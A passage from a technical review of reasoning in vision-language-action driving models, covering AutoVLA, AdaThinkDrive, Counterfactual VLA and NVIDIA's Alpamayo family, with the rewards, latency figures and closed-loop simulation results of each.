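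The tokens come from real vehicle movements in Waymo's motion dataset. Zhou and colleagues cut the recordings into half-second pieces and describe each piece by where the vehicle's outline ends up relative to its starting position. K-disk clustering then selects pieces one after another, so that no two final outlines lie within 5 centimetres of each other on average. The resulting codebook contains 2,048 movements, each with a forward distance, a sideways distance and a change of heading (Δx, Δy, Δθ).

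For training, software replaces each half second of a recorded drive with the nearest token. When the model plans, it writes ten tokens, which make up a five-second trajectory. Each movement starts from the position and heading where the last one ended, so repeating a token that includes a turn produces a curve. For example, a token might move the car 5 metres forward and 0.3 metres left, and turn it 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the left. The first use takes the car to (5.0, 0.3), and the second takes it to about (9.9, 1.1) because the car is already pointing left.

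The size of the codebook is a compromise between accuracy and unused tokens. With 256 tokens, the reconstructed trajectories deviated from the recorded ones by 6.9 centimetres on average. The error fell to 1.8 centimetres with 2,048 tokens and 1.4 with 4,096, but almost a tenth of the 4,096 tokens went unused.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version on the same data that wrote waypoints as text. It scored 71.3 PDMS, compared with 80.5 for the version with action tokens, and took almost twice as long. But action tokens do not guarantee a drivable path, because the codebook does not prevent impossible sequences. For example, a token for moving five metres followed by one for standing still would require braking at about twice the acceleration of gravity.

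### Training both modes

The supervised examples come in two formats. A fast example has a short fixed statement that no reasoning is needed, followed by the action tokens. A slow example has a four-part rationale like EMMA's before the action tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, generated the rationales, using the driver's true action as a hint. Human annotators checked 3,000 samples and judged 88.8% correct.

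The loss for each example is

loss = w × (L_all + L_action)

L_all is the average loss over all tokens in the answer, and L_action is the average over the action tokens. In an answer with 400 reasoning tokens and ten action tokens, the action tokens would make up only 2.4% of L_all. Adding L_action raises their share of the total to just over half. The weight w is 40 for slow examples, which contain reasoning, and 1 for fast ones. Slow examples make up about 48,500 of the 185,000 examples in the combined nuPlan and nuScenes data, or roughly a quarter, but account for about 93% of the total weight.

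SFT teaches the model how to answer in each format, but not when to use each one. Zhou and colleagues randomly chose which nuPlan scenes would include reasoning, so in most of the training data, the use of reasoning is unrelated to the scene's difficulty. The model has to learn to connect the two during reinforcement learning.

### How AutoVLA's reward penalizes reasoning

AutoVLA's GRPO stage uses the reward

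r = r_driving − 0.3 × r_length, with r_length = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.002 × (L − 400)))

where L is the length of the reasoning. On NAVSIM, r_driving is the PDMS on a scale from 0 to 1. If L counts tokens, the penalty is 0.093 for no reasoning, 0.150 for 400 tokens and 0.194 for 700. A chain of 400 tokens must therefore raise PDMS by 0.057, or 5.7 points out of 100, to earn back its cost.

That penalty is large. In AdaThinkDrive's comparison after reinforcement learning, always reasoning added an average of 0.6 points. If AutoVLA's reasoning has a similar benefit, it outweighs the penalty only in scenes where it prevents a serious failure, such as a collision that would reduce PDMS to zero. On the Waymo dataset, where the driving reward is (2 − ADE)/10, the same chain must reduce the average displacement error (ADE) by 0.57 metres to offset the penalty.

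GRPO's rescaling strengthens the effect in easy scenes. When all the sampled trajectories score alike, the answers differ only in length, and the shorter ones receive positive advantages, but length hardly matters when one trajectory hits a vehicle and another avoids it. The model can therefore learn to reason selectively without labels for hard scenes.

After this stage, AutoVLA's PDMS rose from 80.5 to 89.1, and its average runtime fell by 66.8%, from 3.95 seconds to about 1.31. Fast answers take 1.07 seconds on average and slow ones, which include reasoning, take 10.5. These runtimes suggest that AutoVLA reasoned in roughly 30% of scenes before reinforcement learning and in 2 or 3% afterward, or somewhat more if the reasoning also became shorter. Most of the 8.6-point PDMS gain therefore probably comes from better trajectories in fast mode.

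Other results from AutoVLA suggest that reasoning adds little in ordinary scenes. With fewer than 50,000 training samples, models trained with reasoning did no better on NAVSIM than models trained on actions alone, though they did better with more data. On nuScenes, where many scenes are uneventful, training with reasoning reduced the average L2 error only from 0.71 to 0.70 metres. On Waymo's harder scenes, it raised the rater score from 6.94 to 7.13 for a model with one camera and no pretraining on other driving datasets. With several cameras and that pretraining, the gain was only 0.04.

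Like other rewards based on the trajectory, this one does not test whether the trajectory follows from the reasoning. A KAIST study tested this by rewriting AutoVLA's reasoning.

### How AdaThinkDrive's reward picks a mode

AdaThinkDrive rewards the choice of mode directly. For each training scene, the model produces 12 answers, some with reasoning and some without. Each answer earns up to one point each for PDMS, correct format and an accurate endpoint. A fourth reward gives one point to every answer in the preferred mode and nothing to the others.

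The scene's label sets the initial preference, which is to answer directly for Level 1 and to reason for Levels 2 and 3. In a Level 1 scene, the preference switches to reasoning only if reasoned answers are in the majority and their average PDMS is above both 0.9 and the average for direct answers. The same rule applies in reverse to Levels 2 and 3. Luo and colleagues start from the labels because a model without them may collapse into using one mode for every scene.

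These conditions can give the worse mode a higher reward. Suppose that in a Level 1 scene, five answers with reasoning have an average PDMS of 0.95 and seven without it have an average of 0.85. Reasoning produced better driving, but fewer answers used it, so the direct answers receive the extra point, which is ten times the difference in PDMS. Or suppose that reasoning raises the average from 0.3 to 0.8. The scene is clearly difficult, but 0.8 is below the threshold, so the direct answers again receive the point.

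### Counterfactual VLA: proposing a plan and then revising it

Before proposing a plan, AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive decide whether to reason. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from NVIDIA and two universities that decides after writing a first plan. The plan is a series of meta-actions that specify speed, turning and lane for each stretch of the next 6.4 seconds. The model then writes either "Action:" and goes straight to the trajectory, or "Thinking:". After "Thinking:", it describes what would go wrong if the car followed the plan, writes a corrected series of meta-actions and then outputs the trajectory.

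In one example, the first plan doesn't account for a crossing pedestrian who is visible in the telephoto camera. The model identifies this omission in its reasoning and revises the plan so that the car slows down and waits. The model describes the predicted consequence only in words. It does not simulate the plan, and nothing checks that the consequence would follow.

The training data come from the model's mistakes. Peng and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model twice on each training scene, generating six trajectories each time. The model used its own meta-actions in the first run and meta-actions derived from the human drive in the second. They kept a scene if the best trajectory from the first run was more than 0.5 metres off and the supplied meta-actions reduced the error. They then used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to generate an explanation of why the model's plan was worse than the human's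 and how to change it. During training, they left the faulty first plan out of the loss so the model would not learn to repeat it.

The same comparison shows that the trajectory depends on the meta-actions. Supplying the correct ones reduced the error of the best of six trajectories from 0.84 to 0.48 metres. Some of this improvement is expected because the correct meta-actions reveal what the human driver did, but a decoder that ignored them would not have improved.

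Peng and colleagues also forced the finished model to think always or never. The errors below are for models without route information:

| Model | Best of six trajectories (ADE) | Average of six trajectories (ADE) |
|---|---|---|
| Before counterfactual training | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| Retrained on the selected hard scenes, without reasoning | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, forced never to think | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
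| Counterfactual VLA, choosing (thinks in 15% of scenes) | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, forced always to think | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |

Forcing the model to reason every time was clearly harmful. Its revisions reduced the overlap between its meta-actions and the human's from 0.913 to 0.857. But almost all the reasoning in this model's training data explained why a plan was wrong, so when it is forced to reason about a good plan, it probably finds a fault anyway and makes an unnecessary change. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that learned to reason in every scene.

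The benefit of choosing when to reason is less clear. Choosing gives the lowest error for the best of six trajectories, but never reasoning gives a lower average error, which matters because a car can follow only one trajectory. Peng and colleagues also retrained a model on the same hard scenes without any reasoning, and it achieved about two thirds of the improvement in best-of-six error. The predicted collision rate fell from 2.24% before counterfactual training to 1.91% after it, but they do not report a collision rate for the retrained model.

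### What a delay costs on the road

While the model computes a plan, the car keeps moving on an old one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, compare AutoVLA's latency with that of their own model, Curious-VLA. The table adds AutoVLA's slow mode and AdaThinkDrive, and converts each time into distance at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and 30 metres per second (108 km/h):

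| System | Time per plan | Distance at 10 m/s | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, text waypoints | 9.31 s | 93 m | 279 m |
| AutoVLA, action tokens | 3.95 s | 40 m | 119 m |
| AutoVLA, after reinforcement learning | 1.31 s | 13 m | 39 m |
| AutoVLA, slow mode only | 10.5 s | 105 m | 315 m |
| Curious-VLA, always reasons | 1.57 s | 16 m | 47 m |
| AdaThinkDrive | 0.74 s | 7 m | 22 m |

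The systems ran on different hardware, so small differences mean little. Zhou and colleagues themselves report 7.65 seconds for text waypoints, not 9.31. The other two AutoVLA figures match their results, and Chen and colleagues may have taken them from that paper. AdaThinkDrive ran inference on eight GPUs, far more than a car would normally carry.

AutoVLA plans five seconds ahead, so a plan that takes 9.31 seconds to generate is out of date before it arrives, and one that takes 3.95 seconds has about one second left. Reinforcement learning brings the average down to a more useful level, but mainly by making slow answers rarer. When the model does reason, the delay may still be close to ten seconds, and if it reasons in the right scenes, those are the ones where a quick response matters most.

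Shorter reasoning avoids part of this problem. Curious-VLA reasons in every scene but uses a concise template and a single camera. With three billion parameters, it reaches a PDMS of 90.3, the same as AdaThinkDrive with eight billion, so a model can match that score without learning when to reason. In an ablation before reinforcement learning, adding reasoning raised the score of Chen and colleagues' model from 83.9 to 85.6.

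### Writing the reasoning faster

Gu and colleagues divide the reasoning into named fields, such as traffic lights and critical objects, so that the model can write some of them in parallel. A dependency graph specifies which fields must be finished before another can begin. For example, the model can write the fields for traffic lights and signs at the same time because they do not depend on each other, but it must finish both before it starts the summary of traffic rules.

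In each pass through the network, the model writes one token for every field that is ready. If the lights take 15 tokens, the signs 20 and the summary 25, writing them in sequence takes 60 passes. Writing the lights and signs in parallel, then the summary, takes 20 + 25 = 45. Each pass is hardly slower, because a GPU that generates one token at a time spends most of each pass moving data from memory. An attention mask stops each field from using others that may still be incomplete.

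Across four model configurations, the method made reasoning 3.1 to 4.1 times faster and planning as a whole 1.9 to 3.1 times faster. In the three models that write trajectories as tokens, parallel reasoning was slightly more accurate than sequential reasoning. In the fourth, which generates trajectories by flow matching, the ADE over 6.4 seconds was 4.02 metres without reasoning, 2.23 with sequential reasoning and 2.78 with parallel reasoning, so parallel reasoning lost almost a third of the improvement. With parallel reasoning, that model was the fastest of the four, at 2.7 seconds per plan.

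Another approach is speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts several tokens at once and the full model checks them in a single pass, keeping those it accepts. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, whose reasoning is only about 16 tokens long. The full model accepted an average of 5.6 drafted tokens at a time. Together with other speedups, such as reusing computations from earlier video frames, this reduced the total time from 717 to 151 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 4.5 metres. The best-of-six error rose by about 0.08 metres.

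Dinh and Khan (2026) make Alpamayo's reasoning step about four times faster with a drafter that attends to the car's past trajectory (*Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*). The method works because the wording of the reasoning is predictable. If past motion is enough to guess much of the text, that part of the text gives the trajectory generator little that it could not get from the same history.

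*AutoMoT* (2026) runs reasoning and action at different rates, so the car does not have to wait for the text. The trajectory may then rely on reasoning about a slightly earlier scene. Latent-CoT-Drive reasons in latent tokens instead of words.

### Does the model reason in the scenes that need it?

AdaThinkDrive reasons often in challenging scenes partly because of how it was trained. Luo and colleagues measure this rate with the same three levels that supplied the initial labels for the reward, so a model that had only learned to recognize road boundaries and nearby vehicles would also do well. Neither criterion covers traffic lights, so an empty junction with a red light could count as simple. Reasoning does improve performance in Levels 2 and 3, which shows that the labels have some connection with its usefulness, but only on average.

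AutoVLA's reward uses no such labels, so its choices about when to reason are more informative in principle. Zhou and colleagues give examples in which the model answers directly on curved roads and reasons where several traffic rules apply, but they do not report how often it reasons at each level of difficulty.

Counterfactual VLA has the best evidence, because Peng and colleagues define difficulty by the model's own errors. The model rarely reasons when following another vehicle and does so more often when turning, changing lanes or meeting pedestrians and cyclists. It reasons more often when its trajectory error is higher, and reasoning also helps more in those cases. But the error is measured against what one human driver did. If changing lanes and staying behind a slow van are both safe, a model that chooses differently from the human driver has a large error, so it may learn to treat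 some scenes as difficult when they are only ambiguous.

A stronger test would be to run the same trained model in both modes on every scene and check whether it had chosen the mode that drove better. AdaThinkDrive's fixed-mode baselines can't be used for this because they are separately trained models. Counterfactual VLA's forced-mode comparison comes close, but its results support opposite conclusions depending on whether the best or the average trajectory is measured.

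The gains from choosing when to reason have also not been tested in closed loop. AdaThinkDrive's results come from NAVSIM, where other road users do not react, and Counterfactual VLA's come from recorded drives. AutoVLA drove in the CARLA simulator, where it scored 78.84 on Bench2Drive and completed 57.7% of routes successfully, slightly more than the planner ORION with 77.74 and 54.6%. But Zhou and colleagues used the model from before reinforcement learning, when it had not yet learned when to reason, and did not compare its fast and slow modes.

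The simulator queried AutoVLA every half second of simulated time. Even a fast answer takes about a second to compute, so the simulation must have paused while the model worked. NAVSIM likewise scores a trajectory as if it were available immediately. Li and colleagues report that their faster version of Alpamayo had fewer collisions and left the road less often in closed-loop simulation, but they changed several parts of the system at the same time and did not test when it should reason.

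## Alpamayo: a causal explanation that conditions a trajectory generator

Text about a driving scene can be accurate but irrelevant to how the car moves. EMMA's scene descriptions, for example, did not improve its planning. In *Alpamayo-R1*, Cao, Che and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to remove such text from their model's training data. The model writes a short causal explanation, and a separate flow-matching decoder then generates the trajectory with access to that explanation. They tested the model on recorded drives, in simulation and in a real car.

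### Labels that tie a decision to a visible cause

Cao and colleagues found three faults in existing driving explanations. Some only advise the driver to "be cautious" and never commit to an action. Others list things that fit almost any manoeuvre, such as sunny weather or a wide road. Annotators who watch a whole clip before explaining a decision made in the middle of it may also cite something that happened after the decision. A model has no access to later events when it makes a decision, so training on such explanations teaches it to state causes for which it has no evidence.

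Their alternative, the Chain of Causation, links a driving decision to causes that were visible before the car acted. Annotators choose at most one decision about speed from a list of seven, and at most one about steering from a list of eight. The definitions separate manoeuvres that look alike. "Yield", for instance, means slowing for someone who has priority, while "lead obstacle following" means keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The causes come from an open list that includes road users, traffic lights, lane markings and the route, but annotators record only those that influenced the decision. A sentence or two then joins the decision to its causes.

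Most driving gets no such label, because Cao and colleagues picked only clips in which the car had to react to something or prepare for a manoeuvre. In clips where the car reacts, the labelled moment is usually half a second before it changes its behaviour. If a car starts braking for a pedestrian seven seconds into a clip, the labelled moment is at 6.5 seconds, and the model's input covers the two seconds before that.

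The labelling tool first shows annotators only the two seconds of history, in which they mark possible causes. It then shows them the next six seconds. They discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they choose the decision and write an explanation that cites only the causes they had already marked, along with route or traffic-rule information where it applies. A second annotator checks each label, and auditors review 10 to 20% of them. One rule is to prefer the immediate cause, which for a car waiting third in line at a red light is the stopped vehicle ahead.

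People labelled or verified only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, software looked for changes in the car's motion, such as from "maintain speed" to "gentle decelerate", and a large model such as GPT-5 wrote the label. The model also received the future video and trajectory, with instructions to take causes only from the past, so keeping future events out of the stated causes depended on the model following its prompt. The dataset has 700,000 video segments.

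The researchers checked label quality by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. Its answers agreed with human judgements 92% of the time. Structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on whether the stated cause explained the decision. Because GPT-5 was grading a kind of label it had helped write, its agreement with people is more reassuring than the higher score for structured labels.

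The procedure rules out causes the driver could not have seen. Like Poutine's labels, however, it can't establish which visible cause the driver acted on.

### One scene through the model

In one of the paper's examples, construction work has narrowed the road. The images come from two forward-facing cameras, one with a 120-degree view and one with a 30-degree telephoto view. The visual encoder turns a 448-by-280-pixel image into 160 tokens. The model also receives the car's recent motion as tokens, and the route can be included as text.

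These tokens go to Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world and then on more driving data. It generates roughly 40 tokens of reasoning. In this scene, the trained model's reasoning mentions the traffic cones and describes the car as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers".

For every token it processes, the language model stores vectors called keys and values, which it uses through attention when processing later tokens. Alpamayo-R1 passes this store (the KV cache) to its action decoder, which Cao and colleagues call the action expert and which is a smaller network of the same type as the language model. The decoder can therefore attend to the image patches that show the barriers, to the car's past motion and to the words "nudging to the right".

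This is the arrangement p(a | c, x) from the background section, so the decoder can ignore the text. Its direct access to the images helps safety, because it can still detect a barrier that the text leaves out.

The decoder outputs an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends) for each tenth of a second over 6.4 seconds. It uses flow matching to generate all 64 pairs together.

During training, the researchers mix a recorded value a with a random value ε:

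aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The decoder takes the mixture as input and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded value. For example, if the recorded acceleration is −1.0 and the noise is 0.8, the mixture halfway along, at t = 0.5, is −0.1, and the correct direction is −1.8.

When the car is driving, there is no recorded value, so the decoder starts from noise alone. With perfect predictions and five steps, the acceleration in this example would go from 0.8 to 0.44, 0.08, −0.28, −0.64 and −1.0. A different random start can produce a different plan, such as passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right. A network trained to output a single average path might steer between the two and hit the obstacle.

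### From acceleration and curvature to waypoints

A simple motion model called unicycle dynamics converts the controls into positions. It treats the car as a point that moves in the direction it faces. Let v be speed, θ heading, a acceleration, κ curvature and Δt the time step of 0.1 seconds, with primes marking the values after the step:

v′ = v + a·Δt

θ′ = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²

x′ = x + ½·Δt·(v·cos θ + v′·cos θ′)

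y′ = y + ½·Δt·(v·sin θ + v′·sin θ′)

Suppose the car in the construction scene is travelling at 10 metres per second. The decoder outputs an acceleration of −1 metre per second squared and a curvature of −0.02 per metre, a bend to the right with a radius of 50 metres. These values are invented for the example. In the first step, the speed becomes 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, and the heading becomes −0.02 × 10 × 0.1 + 0.0001 = −0.0199 radians. The forward position is 0.05 × (10 + 9.9 × cos 0.0199) = 0.995 metres, and the sideways position is 0.05 × 9.9 × sin(−0.0199) = −0.010 metres. If the decoder repeats the same controls in the second step, the result is:

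| Time | Speed (m/s) | Heading (radians) | Forward (m) | Left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 9.9 | −0.0199 | 0.995 | −0.010 |
| 0.2 s | 9.8 | −0.0396 | 1.979 | −0.039 |

After two steps the car has moved almost two metres forward and four centimetres to the right.

Cao and colleagues chose controls because recorded positions are noisy. At ten positions per second, a five-centimetre error in one position changes the apparent speed by half a metre per second. They therefore fit smooth controls to each recorded drive and train on those. A path built from controls also can't jump backwards, as EMMA's text waypoints could after a single wrong digit, but it can still include a turn too sharp for a real car.

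Cao and colleagues compared a model using this decoder with one of the same size, trained on the same data, that wrote its trajectory as six compressed tokens. The decoder raised the share of trajectories with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. In simulation, it raised the average distance between at-fault incidents from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34 kilometres.

### Three stages of training

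The first stage trains the backbone to predict trajectories. Alpamayo rounds each acceleration and curvature to one of a fixed set of values and gives each value its own token, so a trajectory becomes 128 tokens that the language model can learn to predict like words. The flow-matching decoder trains at the same time, but its gradient is blocked from updating the backbone. The second stage applies supervised fine-tuning on the Chain of Causation data, where the explanation comes before the trajectory tokens.

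The third stage uses a version of GRPO with three rewards:

- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model compares the generated explanation with the label and looks at the latest camera images. It gives 5 points if both behaviour and cause match and 0 if the explanation is unrelated or opposite.
- **Agreement of reasoning and action.** Software converts the trajectory into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer right", then reads the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise. Text that the software can't interpret also receives 0.
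- **Trajectory quality.** This reward penalizes distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerk.

This version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but, unlike the version described earlier, does not divide by the standard deviation, so it does not amplify trivial differences in reward between answers.

Cao and colleagues added the rewards one at a time to a model with half a billion parameters. The results are for the most likely of six answers per scene:

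| Training | Error (ADE) | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

After supervised fine-tuning, text and trajectory agreed in only 62% of cases. In one example, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in the trajectory it generated, the car stopped and never moved off. Rewarding the text alone raised the text's grade by 45% but made agreement worse and the trajectory slightly less accurate. This suggests that the trajectory did not follow the text closely, since better text should otherwise have improved it.

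The agreement reward fixed this, and the trajectory error fell by 9%. The text was by then closer to the human driver's decision, which may have brought the trajectory closer to it too. But the backbone could also earn the reward by learning to describe the path it was going to produce anyway. Some of the rise in agreement may also come from plainer wording, since text that the software could not parse counted as disagreement.

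The agreement reward doesn't depend on the cause given in the text. If the text is "slow down for the cyclist" and the trajectory slows down, the reward is 1 even if the model would have slowed down without the cyclist. Only the reasoning grade depends on the stated cause, and it compares that cause with the label, not with whatever produced the trajectory. Outside groups have since tested the link between the reasoning and the trajectory by replacing Alpamayo's reasoning during simulated drives, and by rewriting its reasons and removing objects from its images.

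The fall in close encounters came mainly from the trajectory reward, which lowered the rate from 6.2% to 3.7% and does not depend on the text. It is also unclear how these gains carry over to the car. Reinforcement learning trains the model through its trajectory tokens, but the car follows the flow-matching decoder, and the paper does not specify which produced the trajectories in this comparison.

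### Results on recorded drives

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the model on the same scenes. One learned only trajectories, one also wrote meta-actions, and one wrote the full causal explanation. The measure is the error of the best of six trajectories over about six seconds:

| Test | Trajectory only | With meta-actions | With causal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
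| 3 billion parameters, no route | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Hard scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 12%" on challenging cases comes from the last row. It amounts to 12.6 centimetres, compared with 4 centimetres for the same model in the ordinary test scenes. If reasoning helps, one would expect a larger gain in harder scenes, and AdaThinkDrive showed a similar pattern.

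In the hard scenes, meta-actions alone produced about half of the improvement. As with EMMA, part of the benefit may come from stating a coarse decision before computing the exact path. The explanation accounts for the other half, but it also contains a decision, chosen from a richer list than the meta-actions, so the experiment can't show how much the stated cause contributed.

All three versions trained on the same scenes, so extra driving data do not explain the difference. But the comparison leaves out a version trained on the explanations that drove without writing them, so the gain in Alpamayo-R1 could come from reasoning while driving, from what the model learned by training on explanations, or from both. Poutine and SimLingo tested such a version and found no measurable benefit from writing the text.

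Model size and data had effects of a similar magnitude. In a separate experiment with general-purpose backbones, increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters cut the error by 11%. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 2 million video segments, at a fixed number of training steps, cut it by 14% when the researchers stopped the smaller run early to limit overfitting. Larger models may also benefit more from reasoning. In the tests without a route, the 3-billion-parameter model was no better than the small one when it produced only trajectories, but clearly better when it also produced explanations.

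The evidence for choosing Cosmos-Reason is its score of 66.2% on LingoQA, a question-answering benchmark about driving scenes, compared with 62.2% for Qwen2.5-VL at the same size. This supports the claim that Cosmos-Reason understands road scenes better, but the benchmark doesn't test planning.

Displacement error also misses much of what matters in driving. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) shows that a car that stays in its lane at a different speed can have a larger average error than one that swerves off the road. KE:SAI is a research group whose members also worked on NAVSIM.

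### Results in AlpaSim

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, tests what happens when the model's trajectories move the car. It reconstructs the scene from a recorded drive in 3D using Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as millions of small translucent blobs. A controller moves the simulated car along the planned trajectory, and AlpaSim renders what the car's cameras would see from the new position, even if the car has left the recorded path. The model then plans again from the new images.

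Cao and colleagues used 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. Each run ended at the first close encounter or when the car left the road. The AlpaSim score is the average number of kilometres between these events.

| Measure | Trajectory only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17.0 ± 3.0% | 11.0 ± 2.0% |
| Close encounter | 4.0 ± 3.0% | 3.0 ± 2.0% |
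| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| AlpaSim score, at-fault encounters only | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

The 35% reduction in road departures corresponds to between four and five scenarios out of 75, and the error ranges do not overlap. This is the paper's best evidence that training with explanations made the driving safer. The 25% reduction in close encounters corresponds to less than one scenario and is well within the error range, so it could easily be due to chance.

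The two models are equal in the last row, which excludes encounters in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car. This is puzzling because the paper's definition still counts road departures, and the reasoning model had a third fewer of them, so it should have scored higher. The reasoning model may have driven a shorter distance, or the result may be noise, given how wide the ranges are.

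The simulation has limits that affect both models. Recorded vehicles don't brake when the car the model is driving slows unexpectedly, so some rear-end encounters would not occur on a real road. The researchers also excluded events in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, to avoid counting errors caused by poor rendering, but this could remove some of the worst driving mistakes.

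### Latency and road tests

On an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.4 ms |
| Processing the input in the backbone | 16.5 ms |
| Writing 40 tokens of reasoning | 70 ms |
| Generating the trajectory in five flow-matching steps | 8.8 ms |

The version without reasoning needed 29 milliseconds to plan, so generating the explanation takes up most of the time in the full version. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres while the model plans with reasoning and 0.9 metres while it plans without. Writing the trajectory as tokens would have raised the total to 312 milliseconds. The short explanations and fast decoder together make Alpamayo-R1 much faster than AutoVLA, whose slow mode needed about ten seconds.

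Cao and colleagues also drove a test vehicle running the model on city streets, and report that it handled complex urban situations without human intervention. In their example, the car slows for a red light, waits, and turns when the light changes to green, and the model gives an explanation that matches what the car does.

This shows that the system can run in a moving car and complete at least some urban drives. A drive without intervention is stronger evidence the longer it is, but the paper doesn't give the distance, the number of trips or a description of the routes. The trajectory-only model did not drive the same roads, so the tests can't support the paper's conclusion that the improvements seen in simulation carried over to real traffic.

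### From Alpamayo 1 to Alpamayo 2 Edge

NVIDIA released a version of the model with about ten billion parameters as Alpamayo 1. The company now uses the name Alpamayo for what its *LLM Info* (2026) describes as an open family of models, simulators and datasets. The figures below for Alpamayo 1 come from its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, and those for the next two models come from NVIDIA's technical introduction to Alpamayo 2 Super.

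| Model | Parameters (backbone + action expert) | AlpaSim score | Best-of-six error over 6.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | about 10 billion in total | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 1.22 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.2 + 2.3 billion | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.916 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32 + 2.3 billion | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.911 m |

NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 1 on 910 simulated scenes and 937 recorded samples, and the later two versions on 913 scenes and 1,434 samples. The scores of 1 and 1.5 are therefore not exactly comparable, but the AlpaSim score nearly doubled, which is probably too large an increase for the change of test set to explain. NVIDIA's model card for 1.5, *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, repeats the percentages from the 2025 paper, including the 12% gain on hard cases, so these come from the original experiments and not from a new test of reasoning.

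Alpamayo 2 Super appeared in August 2026. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the model's training data include about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million Chain of Causation explanations. It can take input from up to seven cameras around the car, and can also write meta-actions, answer questions about a scene and produce labels for other models. NVIDIA measured peak memory use of about 72 gigabytes and presents the model as a teacher for smaller models that run in vehicles.

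Alpamayo 2 Super's backbone is almost four times the size of Alpamayo 1.5's, but the two models perform similarly at driving. Their trajectory errors differby half a centimetre, and the ranges of their AlpaSim scores overlap. 2 Super is more clearly ahead on language, scoring 79.2 against 74.2 on LingoQA and 0.433 against 0.414 on NVIDIA's own benchmark of driving explanations. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scores 0.502 on NVIDIA's benchmark, higher than 2 Super, even though 2 Super was trained on millions of driving explanations.

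Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in November 2026, is meant to run in the car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it has a two-billion-parameter backbone and writes an explanation only when needed, an ability that the 2025 paper had listed as future work. On DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for vehicles, it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from camera image to trajectory, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels about five metres. Alpamayo-R1 took only 99 milliseconds, but that was measured on a workstation card.

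The largest reported gain for 2 Edge comes from reinforcement learning in simulation. NVIDIA trained it in AlpaGym, which lets a model drive in AlpaSim and rewards it for the outcome. Its closed-loop driving was 48.9% better than that of the best version without this training. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes a traffic model in AlpaGym whose vehicles respond to the car, which removes one weakness of the 2025 tests. If NVIDIA also used AlpaSim to measure the gain, it may partly reflect familiarity with the simulator.

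NVIDIA also trained a separate model, AlpaJudge, on human judgements to grade explanations. Its scores can serve as a reward, in place of those from the general reasoning model that graded Alpamayo-R1. In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo to robot navigation.

The improvement from one Alpamayo generation to the next is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the models differ in size, data and training methods. Every generation writes explanations, so the comparison includes no model without them.

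### A small model without reasoning

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents such a model. It has 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1.5, and contains no language model. KE:SAI reports that the model scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim.

The model receives the car's speed and two images from the front camera, one current and one from one second earlier. It can also receive up to three target points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. Its planner uses flow matching, as Alpamayo's does. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on eight H100 processors, using about 1,800 hours of driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1. The 1,800 hours were public data, mostly from NVIDIA's open dataset, with about seven hours from AlpaSim's training scenes.

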